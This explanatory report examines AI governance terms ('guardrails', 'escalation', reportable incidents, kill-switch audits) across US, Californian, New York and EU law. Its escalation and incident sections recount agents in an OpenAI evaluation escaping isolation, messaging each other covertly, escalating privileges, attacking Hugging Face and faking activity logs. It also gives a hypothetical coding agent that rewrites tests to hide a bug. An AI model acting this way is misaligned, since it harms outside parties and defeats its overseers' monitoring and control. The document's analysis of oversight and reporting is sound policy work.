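Politicians often use "guardrails" for public policy in general. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) includes an order about job losses in the state's "commonsense guardrails". The same passage also mentions SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, and rules on deepfakes, watermarks and government procurement. Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) applies "workable guardrails" to a non-binding draft report by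 academics.

Australia came closer to making "guardrail" a legal term. In September 2024 its government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. These were duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI, such as testing models, keeping records, enabling human control, and letting people challenge decisions that affect them. A software filter might have helped a company meet one or two of these duties, but the company would still have had to keep records. The government set the proposal aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

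President Trump stretched the word further in September 2026. Roytburg reports that on the morning of a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A prosecutor can deter a company from breaking the law and punish it afterwards, but cannot block a particular request, so this guardrail shares little with the filter except a broad purpose.

A legislature can repeal a statutory guardrail, a governor can withdraw an executive order, and a court can strike down either. An auditor can test whether a company has complied with a specific duty, but cannot determine from an audit of one company whether the law reduces harm.

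### Joint guardrails after Shenzhen

The least specific use came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were required, but gave no details. The official Chinese line it quotes calls on the two countries to coordinate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control", but has no equivalent of "guardrails". The column also uses the word for new limits that Alibaba put on its latest model, so the same term describes both a diplomatic understanding and a product feature.

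Translation changed the term again. RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported an agreement to work out joint *mery bezopasnosti*, which can mean either safety measures or security measures. The Russian phrase drops the road metaphor. An agreement to work out joint measures is also a little more definite than an agreement that something is required.

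Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about military uses, but reports of his remarks suggest two different limits. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him as saying that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second limit would allow AI to take minor military actions alone, and it doesn't define "major".

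Trump probably did not mean regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. In September, Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) then reported an agreement to create a channel. This is much easier to check, because an observer could see whether the channel exists and whether a known incident led to a message.

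At that September meeting, the leaders also agreed on vocabulary, though not on the word "guardrail". The White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also used the term to name their new forum, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was due to meet by November.

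Governments set diplomatic guardrails, and either side can usually abandon them. Checking whether governments are keeping to one requires a written commitment and some means of verification. When Trump announced "joint guardrails", they had neither. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's compliance.

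| Sense | Who sets the limit | Who can remove it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime check | Deployer or model provider | Whoever administers the software | Send harmful and harmless requests and count both kinds of error |
| Trained behaviour | Model developer | Anyone who can retrain the model | Send the same requests to the model with no filters |
| Usage policy or contract term | Supplier, or both parties | Supplier by waiver, or both by a new agreement | Read the clause and compare it with records of use |
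| Law or public policy | Legislature or government | Legislature, government or a court | Check compliance with each duty |
| Agreement between states | Governments | Usually any party that withdraws | Verify a written commitment |

### A definition that covers almost everything

Some writers use a definition broad enough to cover most of this variety. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, define guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries that constrain AI behavior" to keep it safe, lawful and as intended. They wrote the framework mainly for clinical research, where regulators expect companies to document their controls.

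Their examples cover the whole life of a system. During design, a company excludes harmful or biased data from training, validates inputs and controls access. Before release, it attacks its own guardrails to test them and records the results in a verification report. Once the system is in use, the company filters outputs, monitors behaviour and sends flagged cases to a person.

This broad definition would help a hospital that thought only of filters and might otherwise forget to decide who reviews a flagged patient record. The verification report is also a good idea, since an auditor could ask to see it.

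But the definition is too broad for a contract. Kandikatla and Radeljić count "model explainability" as a technical guardrail, although explaining a decision doesn't constrain it. They treat monitoring, safety and data governance as separate parts of the framework, yet also list real-time monitoring, fail-safe triggers and limits on training data as guardrails. A supplier could deliver a training manual and a dashboard and claim to have provided guardrails, when the buyer expected software that blocks dangerous requests.

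In the narrow technical use, "guardrail" means only a filter on inputs, outputs and tool calls. An auditor then knows what to test, but may never ask who can switch the filter off. The solution is probably to keep this narrow meaning and write separate requirements for the people who manage the filter.

### Whether official texts prefer "safeguards"

Another proposal is to avoid "guardrail" in compliance documents. *The Terminology Divergence in AI Governance*, a marketing page for the SafeguardsAI brand, argues that regulators and standards bodies use "safeguards" while vendors use "guardrails". It counts 37 uses of "safeguards" in the EU AI Act, 47 in ISO/IEC 42001 and three in NIST's main risk framework, and no uses of "guardrails" in any of them.

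The figures are hard to trust. The page refers to 40 to 50 certified Fortune 500 organisations and, a little further down, to "at least 4-5". It quotes Article 9 of the EU AI Act as requiring "risk management measures and safeguards", but the adopted article requires "appropriate and targeted risk management measures" and does not add safeguards. It also quotes a clause 8.2.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, although clause 8.2 has no numbered subdivisions.

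The general claim is partly right. The EU AI Act uses "safeguards", but mostly for legal protections rather than for what an engineer calls a guardrail. For example, a provider that processes sensitive personal data to correct bias in a high-risk system must apply safeguards for people's fundamental rights. The Act generally uses "measures" for the technical and organisational work of controlling risk.

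The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, mainly uses a third term, "safety mitigations". Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse certain requests, which are the first two senses of "guardrail". NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models instead calls such protections "safeguards".

The vendors don't fit the pattern either. Amazon and Nvidia sell or distribute filtering software with "Guardrails" in its name, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy use "safeguards", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly uses "mitigations". Among official texts, Australia's proposal and the Californian statements used "guardrails". Journalists seem to use the words interchangeably. Roytburg's headline about the September summit has "guardrails", while The Business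 Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) has "safeguards" for the same meeting.

Word choice seems to depend more on the kind of document than on who wrote it. Product names and political speeches tend to use "guardrails", while documents that set out duties or thresholds tend to use "safeguards", "measures" or "mitigations". The marketing page's practical advice is reasonable, because a compliance officer who copies the wording of the applicable law will make an auditor's work easier.

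It won't make the requirement any clearer, though, because "safeguard" is no better defined. The EU AI Act's list of definitions contains neither word. The page offers an "official FTC definition of 'safeguards'" from a US Federal Trade Commission rule, but the passage it quotes defines an "information security program" as the safeguards a company uses, without defining "safeguards" itself.

If the invoice company replaced "the agent must have guardrails" with "the agent must have appropriate safeguards", its auditor would still not know whether to test a filter, question the model or read the supplier's contract. The company could instead write that the payment interface rejects any payment above €10,000 or to an account that finance has not approved, and that only the finance director may change those rules. If it also used a classifier to spot suspicious invoices, it could set a maximum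 for each error rate and specify the sample of invoices to test it on. The auditor could check these requirements without deciding whether to call them guardrails.

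## Escalation: who is told, what response follows, and what sets it off

A rule that rejects every payment above €10,000 will also reject some genuine ones, so the invoice company's agent needs a way to send large payments to someone who can approve them. Engineers call this escalation. The word also describes an employee reporting a problem to senior management, a response that grows stronger in steps, an intruder gaining access rights, and a war getting worse. A company that promises to "escalate" an incident could mean telling someone, taking action, or both.

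### An agent asks a person to decide

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent hands a decision to a person. Before every action with real consequences, the agent retrieves the rules that apply and reasons about whether they allow the action. It then goes ahead, changes its plan to comply, or escalates.

The agent must escalate if a general rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it remains unsure whether the rules allow the action. It suspends the action and sends a message with the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation, and its reasoning to a person, who then decides.

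This was tried on a supermarket supply chain. In one scenario, a purchasing agent tries to place a $45,000 order, but one of its rules requires human approval for orders above $10,000. The agent holds the order and messages the supply chain manager, who approves it.

Another rule requires human confirmation for anything irreversible, and lists purchase orders as an example. Read literally, this covers orders of any size, so the $10,000 limit adds little. At the invoice company, a similar rule would produce a hundred messages for a hundred invoices, and by the forty-first the accountant may be approving them without looking. The messages would also do little to stop the fraud unless they showed that the supplier's bank details had recently changed, which the agent might leave out.

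The agent made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs. Bandara and colleagues stress that all 19 of its escalations were justified. But 20 runs called for an escalation, and the agent failed to escalate in one of the ten runs with the $45,000 order. The figure for justified escalations doesn't count that miss, and a company worried about fraud would care more about a miss than a false alarm.

Escalation stops much less than a kill switch does, although the paper calls it a "hard stop". The agent holds back one action, and a person can release it with a single approval. The stop also isn't guaranteed, because the instruction to stop and ask is text in the agent's system prompt and works only if the model follows it. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a separate, deterministic layer of enforcement for anyone who needs certainty. The invoice company's payment interface would be such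 a layer, since it would hold a €45,000 payment even if the model had classified the payment as acceptable. A contract that requires a "hard stop" should specify whether the model or another program enforces it.

### When nobody answers

*Think Before You Act* has no rule for an escalation that nobody answers, so the order presumably waits until the manager returns. Under the timed pause described earlier, the agent can instead resume when the time limit runs out. OpenAI is working on having its systems terminate an evaluation if the staff they page don't respond within a short period.

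An agent that gets no reply to an escalation may therefore have to wait, continue or stop, depending on the task. Waiting is usually safe for a payment. An agent halfway through moving a database to a new server may need to finish or reverse the current step before it waits, or it could leave two incomplete copies.

Sometimes many people receive a warning and none of them acts. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. No one there was responsible for pressing the button, although everyone was allowed to. An agent that sends its escalations to a shared mailbox has a similar weakness. The company would do better to name one person to receive them, set a time limit for a response, and name the next person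 to ask.

### Staff raise an alarm

Companies also use "escalation" to mean passing a problem up to people with more authority. OpenAI had several chances to do this before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using a message board there too, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that an intruder had administrator-level control of the store of software components. They took the store offline and rebuilt it.

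According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, or how much the communication between agents mattered, when the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. Staff had seen much of the problem by then, but what they knew had not reached the people who could have stopped the evaluations from resuming.

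OpenAI is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. It also plans to decide who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. Staff then have another 30 minutes, as mentioned earlier, to establish that the alert is a false alarm, so a serious problem could continue for an hour without anyone missing a target.

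OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But an alert alone would not have been enough, since staff responded to the alert of 27 June and still let the run continue.

It is less clear whom OpenAI told outside the company. When The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had notified it, the bureau declined to comment. Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI later argued that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour.

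### Stronger measures, wider access and war

Escalation can also mean moving to a stronger response. The graduated framework in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, ranges from throttling a system to shutting it down. The framework would apply once there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had occurred.

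A company can tell someone new about a problem or strengthen its response, and it can do either without the other. It can tell its chief executive, for example, without slowing the agent. Gruetzemacher's version of escalation combines the two, since each stronger measure needs approval from someone with authority. A contract that only requires a vendor to "escalate within one hour" does not combine them, so the vendor could comply by making a phone call and leaving the agent running as before.

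In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access rights that nobody intended to grant. OpenAI used the term in its first statement for part of the agents' route to the internet. An agent that escalates in this sense is attacking the system, whereas escalating to a manager is what its designers wanted. A dashboard showing "12 agent escalations" could mean either, and always writing "privilege escalation" in full would avoid the ambiguity.

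Military writers use "escalation" for a conflict that spreads or grows more intense, often because each side is responding to the other. A defence ministry might therefore want to reword a contract that says an agent "escalates when uncertain".

### What counts as an incident

Every kind of escalation except the intruder's needs a trigger, and several laws now define one for AI incidents.

H.R. 9917 uses the term "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives draft lists four kinds, all of which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

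- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The first item doesn't specify who interferes, so it could apply to interference by an employee. The last, a loss-of-control scenario, is the broadest because it covers any case in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights, but introduces them with "including", so they don't limit the definition.

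*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes this as a short list of four events, but the fourth could cover many cases. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent rewrites the test so that the bug no longer shows. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The definition has no minimum level of harm, so a company that took it literally might have to report such behaviour constantly.

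California chose a much narrower trigger. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

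New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a significant reversal, because the governor's own proposal had followed California's wording.

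An official analysis by a California State Assembly committee wrongly gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, whereas the statute sets it at 15 days from the incident's discovery. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own role on 20 July. Had the attack been reportable, the deadline would have been 28 July by the committee's account and 4 August under the statute.

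The EU AI Act uses "serious incident" in two separate reporting duties. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 covers high-risk systems and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act's definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, though Article 55 applies to *models*. The only deadline in Article 55 is "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

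| Text | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Covered incident | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage; or interference with a shutdown, concealment or loss of control, with no minimum harm | 15 days after the company becomes aware | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
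| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Same as California | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after awareness; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
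| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Act's general definition; the code of practice adds cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; five or fifteen days under the code for the cases above | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If a malfunctioning agent lost $200 million of other people's money without hurting anyone, the loss would be a covered incident under H.R. 9917. In California and New York, it would be well below the $1 billion threshold, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had also been deceptive in the way the statutes describe. In the EU, it would probably count as serious harm to property, but it would have to be reported only if the agent was a high-risk system or ran on a model with systemic risk.

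None of these deadlines would let a government interrupt an attack in progress. KQED reported that the intruder at Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Perez points out that the state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to halt a running system.

H.R. 9917 has the opposite problem, because the same definition triggers both a report within 15 days and the Secretary's power to order a shutdown. A broad definition is sensible for a short report, which takes little effort, but harder to justify for an order that could cut off millions of users. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recommend wide triggers for light duties and narrow ones for heavier duties. Applying that to the bill would mean splitting its definition in two.

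### Would the July attack have counted?

The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have been a covered incident under H.R. 9917, although the bill's sponsors cite the attack in support of it.

OpenAI has not published the cost of the computing power used for the research prototype that did most of the damage, so the prototype may fall below the bill's $100 million threshold. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so whether the bill applies need not depend on the prototype.

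Apart from the exclusion for testing, the agents' behaviour fits the definition quite well. OpenAI intended them to solve a test, but they broke into another company's systems to look for help and got around the controls meant to isolate them. Mission Local, summarising the outside investigation, reports that they faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism.

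A lawyer for the company would argue that all of this happened during structured testing. ExploitGym was a planned evaluation with set tasks and a scorer. The agents reached Hugging Face during the runs, while they were still working on their tasks. On this reading, the exclusion covers whatever a model does during a test, wherever the effects occur.

A lawyer for the government would start from the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, and they were not a simulation. The agents had also left OpenAI's own test environment, which it had described as "highly isolated". On this reading, the attack took place outside the test even though the test was still running. This reading also fits the exclusion's likely purpose of letting companies look for dangerous behaviour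 in a laboratory without reporting every discovery.

The company's reading is probably closer to the text. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that also takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. "Other structured testing" must therefore lack at least one of those features, possibly the controlled environment. The government could reply that "other" should cover only testing of a similar kind, but the bill does not define "structured testing".

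A company could then run a thousand agents in an evaluation for months, and nothing they did to outsiders would be a covered incident. The drafters could prevent this by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects people who have not agreed to take part, or systems whose owners have not agreed. Companies would still be free to provoke bad behaviour inside the laboratory.

SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which applies only to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably would not have protected OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar view, but find the rest of the definition hard to satisfy. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding about the logs strengthens the case for deception. Arnold and Llerena thought it hardest to show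 that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it had injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

California officials concluded that the attack was not reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The European position is also uncertain. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly resembles one. TNW adds that Article 55's duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the prototype. That argument doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, since Perez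 cites a report of its release dated 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor classed the attack as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure, though the OECD states that the monitor's entries are not its official view. The European Commission wants to align its reporting with the OECD's framework where possible. But the EU definition requires a disruption to be "serious and irreversible", and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

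### When the company judges its own trigger

Under all of these laws, the company usually decides first whether anything reportable has happened. It holds the logs, interprets the definition and knows when it discovered the problem. A regulator that receives no report can't easily tell whether there was no incident or the company read the definition narrowly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

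It makes sense to rely on the company at first because it can examine its own systems within minutes, while an outside agency might need weeks to understand the logs. A regulator would also gain little from a report on every minor fault. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

But definitions like SB 53's can require a company to establish deception or increased catastrophic risk before it has to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that nobody can establish either without an investigation, and that one purpose of reporting is to prompt one. They also warn that if a duty arises only from what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to look less carefully.

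Company safety frameworks give developers even more discretion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and comply with the framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. The state can enforce a framework, but the company writes it and can amend it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

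The wording mattered again in August, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold, although OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The company's commitment to halt development depended on whether the model had reached the threshold, which the company itself decided. The EU AI Act has a related weakness. Ansari cites Carey's critique that using "systemic risk" as a trigger lets private companies make important decisions about what counts as a risk.

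Legislators can reduce this discretion while still leaving the first decision to the company. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps because an investigator could later compare the logs with the date of the report and argue that the company knew enough to report sooner. California and New York also accept reports from members of the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file one, though officials need not review it. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary decide whether an incident had occurred and subpoena documents, but someone would still have to tell the Secretary about it.

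Another option is a trigger that staff can observe without judging a model's intentions. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, when a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a brief notice first and the details later. A law could require such a notice whenever an agent in a closed test environment reaches an outside network without permission. At OpenAI this first happened in May, and an internal team noticed it at around the same time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This trigger would also catch many harmless configuration errors, so the agency would need enough technical staff to sort through the notices.

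## How differing definitions change the result of an audit

Customers and regulators who don't want to rely on a company's own judgement can require an audit. An outside auditor has less reason than the company to interpret a rule in the company's favour, but still has to decide what the rule's terms mean. If nobody has defined those terms, two competent auditors can examine the same system and report opposite results.

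### From a requirement to a finding

Suppose a payment company's contract requires an online shop to be able to stop its AI agents in an emergency. To comply, the shop adopts a control and collects evidence that it exists. An auditor then tests the control and reports a finding, such as whether it worked.

The shop can write the control itself or take one from a catalogue such as the Secure Controls Framework, whose 1,534 controls include one called "Agent Kill Switch / User Control". The control's 2025 wording, on myctrl.tools' page of the same name, calls for mechanisms that allow "authorized users or operators to immediately halt or disable AI agent activity" if the agent behaves unexpectedly or causes harm.

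An auditor could read nearly every part of this requirement in more than one way. A "mechanism" might be a button or a written instruction to phone the hosting company. "Immediately" might mean within a second or within ten minutes. Because the requirement is to "halt *or* disable", the shop could argue that it complies by disabling the agent's account, even if the agent first finishes its current task. "AI agent activity" might mean the model's output, the program around the model, or everything the agent has started.

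A neighbouring control, the Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026), fills some of the gaps. It requires an organisation to define who is responsible for deactivating an AI system and on what criteria. An organisation that adopted both controls still wouldn't have to define what counts as stopped.

A feature may also be called a kill switch and still fail a control that requires one. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that looks for records that repeatedly trigger the same agent task. By default, the limit is five times in 24 hours for one record, and 25 records have to breach it for three days in a row before the feature acts. Even then, switching off the trigger is optional. This may work well for catching a runaway workflow, but it would hardly satisfy a control that requires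 operators to be able to act immediately.

The kill switch from Okta, an identity-management company, fits the control better because an administrator operates it by hand. The administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it, which stops the agent from obtaining new tokens, the temporary passes it needs to use other services. But blocking new tokens is different from cancelling those the agent already holds, and the difference can cost money.

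### An invented case: the refund agent

In this invented case, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. Three copies of the agent program, called workers, run in parallel. Each worker reads a complaint, asks the model whether the customer should get a refund, and puts approved refunds in a shared queue. A script with no AI in it takes one refund a minute from the queue and sends it to the payment service. The script uses a credential the shop issued to the agent, and the payment service accepts each credential for fifteen minutes.

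At 10:00 a supervisor notices that the agent has been approving refunds for goods that nobody returned. Twelve refunds are in the queue, and the current credential was issued at 9:52. She presses the stop button, which blocks the agent's requests to the model, shuts down all three workers within 40 seconds and prevents the shop's system from issuing new credentials. The button doesn't affect the script, the queue or the existing credential, so the script sends six more refunds, from 10:01 to 10:06, before the credential expires at 10:07. The other six stay in the queue.

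Whether this stop passes an audit depends on what "halt" means.

| Definition of "halt" | What the auditor checks | Result at 10:02 | Result at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference halted | The model answers no requests from the agent | Pass | Pass |
| Tool access revoked | The payment service rejects the agent's credential | Fail | Pass |
| All workers ended | No worker is running on the server | Pass | Pass |
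| Safe state reached | No refund is waiting, the payment log is complete, and staff can still issue refunds by hand | Fail | Fail |

Two auditors could watch this stop at 10:02, agree on every fact and still report opposite findings. The shop would prefer the auditor who checks the workers. It could point out that the control refers to AI agent activity, and that the script that sent the six refunds contains no AI. The payment company could reply that the agent had decided on all six refunds.

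Under the tool-access definition, the result depends on when the auditor looks and on how much time the credential happens to have left when someone presses the button. If the shop had issued the credential at 9:59, it would have lasted until 10:14 and the script would have sent all twelve refunds. If the credential had been about to expire, the script would have sent none. A single test could therefore make the same button look perfect or useless. The auditor would do better to work out the worst case from the credential's fifteen-minute life and the script's speed.

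The stop still fails the safe-state test at 10:10 because the script will send the six remaining refunds when someone restarts the agent and the shop issues a new credential.

The four definitions can't be ranked from lenient to strict. Suppose the shop had a different button, which cancelled the credential at once, closed the queue to new entries and moved the twelve refunds to a list for staff to review, but left the workers reading complaints. It would pass the tool-access and safe-state tests and fail the other two, yet it would have kept all the money in the shop's account. An auditor who took "halt" to mean that all workers had ended would fail this button and pass the one that let six bad refunds through.

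An auditor can't solve this problem by always choosing the most demanding definition, because it isn't clear which one that is. The choice depends on what harm the payment company wanted to prevent, which may not be stated in the contract. The auditor can at least report what happened instead of writing "kill switch tested, no exceptions". If the report states that the workers ended within 40 seconds and that six refunds went out afterwards, each reader can apply their own definition.

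### Measuring how far auditors agree

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two auditors reach the same result. But two auditors who tossed coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the auditors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

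Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 systems, and each finds a working kill switch in 60 of them. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. If they actually agree on 70 systems, kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375, which means they have achieved little more than a third of the possible improvement over chance. If they agree on 92 systems, kappa is 0.83.

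Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. If each auditor said yes to 95 of the 100 systems, chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5% of them. The same 92% agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.16, because agreement could exceed chance by at most 9.5 percentage points. It is therefore best to report both the percentage and kappa.

Neither number measures whether the auditors are right. If both auditors check only that the workers have ended, they will agree perfectly about the refund agent and both miss the six refunds.

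### Two language models read the incident reports

Perez measured agreement in this way when he studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Each model read the same reports and applied the same written rules without seeing the other's answers. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving the 1,213 mentioned earlier.

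The models had to determine whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

| Decision | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was central to the harm | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system | 80% | 0.46 |
| Whether a stop was feasible | 60% | 0.32 |

The kappa for what stopped the system probably understates agreement, since in most incidents the answer was "nothing". The 60% agreement on feasibility is low by any measure, and much of the disagreement came from the word "available". The rules distinguished a stop that was "available but not used" from one that was "possible but absent". If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one reader could call the stop available because the switch existed, and another could call it absent because nobody could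 force the company to use it. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the models disagreed about which of the two applied.

Perez resolved the disagreements with a procedure he had fixed in advance, and decided some cases himself. In the final data, 972 incidents (80%) involved no stop. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these, and possible but absent in the other 632. He found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible.

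The 80% depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez recorded no stop, because his rules exclude a withdrawal after the harm is complete. But he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The rule doesn't clearly separate these two cases. His tie-breaking rules generally worked against his thesis, and resolving the contested cases the other way would have raised the share without a stop to about 86%. That check covers only contested cases, however, so it wouldn't reveal a problem with a definition that both models applied in the same way.

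Perez's finding that the missing element was usually legal is the one most likely to attract lawmakers. Of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, he classified 506 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking technology. He warns that this result depends heavily on one classification rule. Under that rule, harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, automatically counted as legal gaps, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. But he also noted in his rules that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher might well have called many of these gaps technical.

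Perez tested the rule's effect by reversing the 78 cases in which he had used it to settle a disagreement. The legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%, depending on how he reclassified them. This is a fairly mild test, because the models had already applied the rule in many other cases, and it appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would be only 41%. That figure is extreme, since some of those gaps might have counted as legal without the rule, but the finding that the gaps are mostly legal is still less certain than the count of 506 out of 632 makes it look. Perez also has no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical, because he recorded that choice only after resolving the disagreements.

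The overall figure is a poor guide to systems like the refund agent. In the incidents involving agentic systems, most of which were vehicles and robots, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical.

The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

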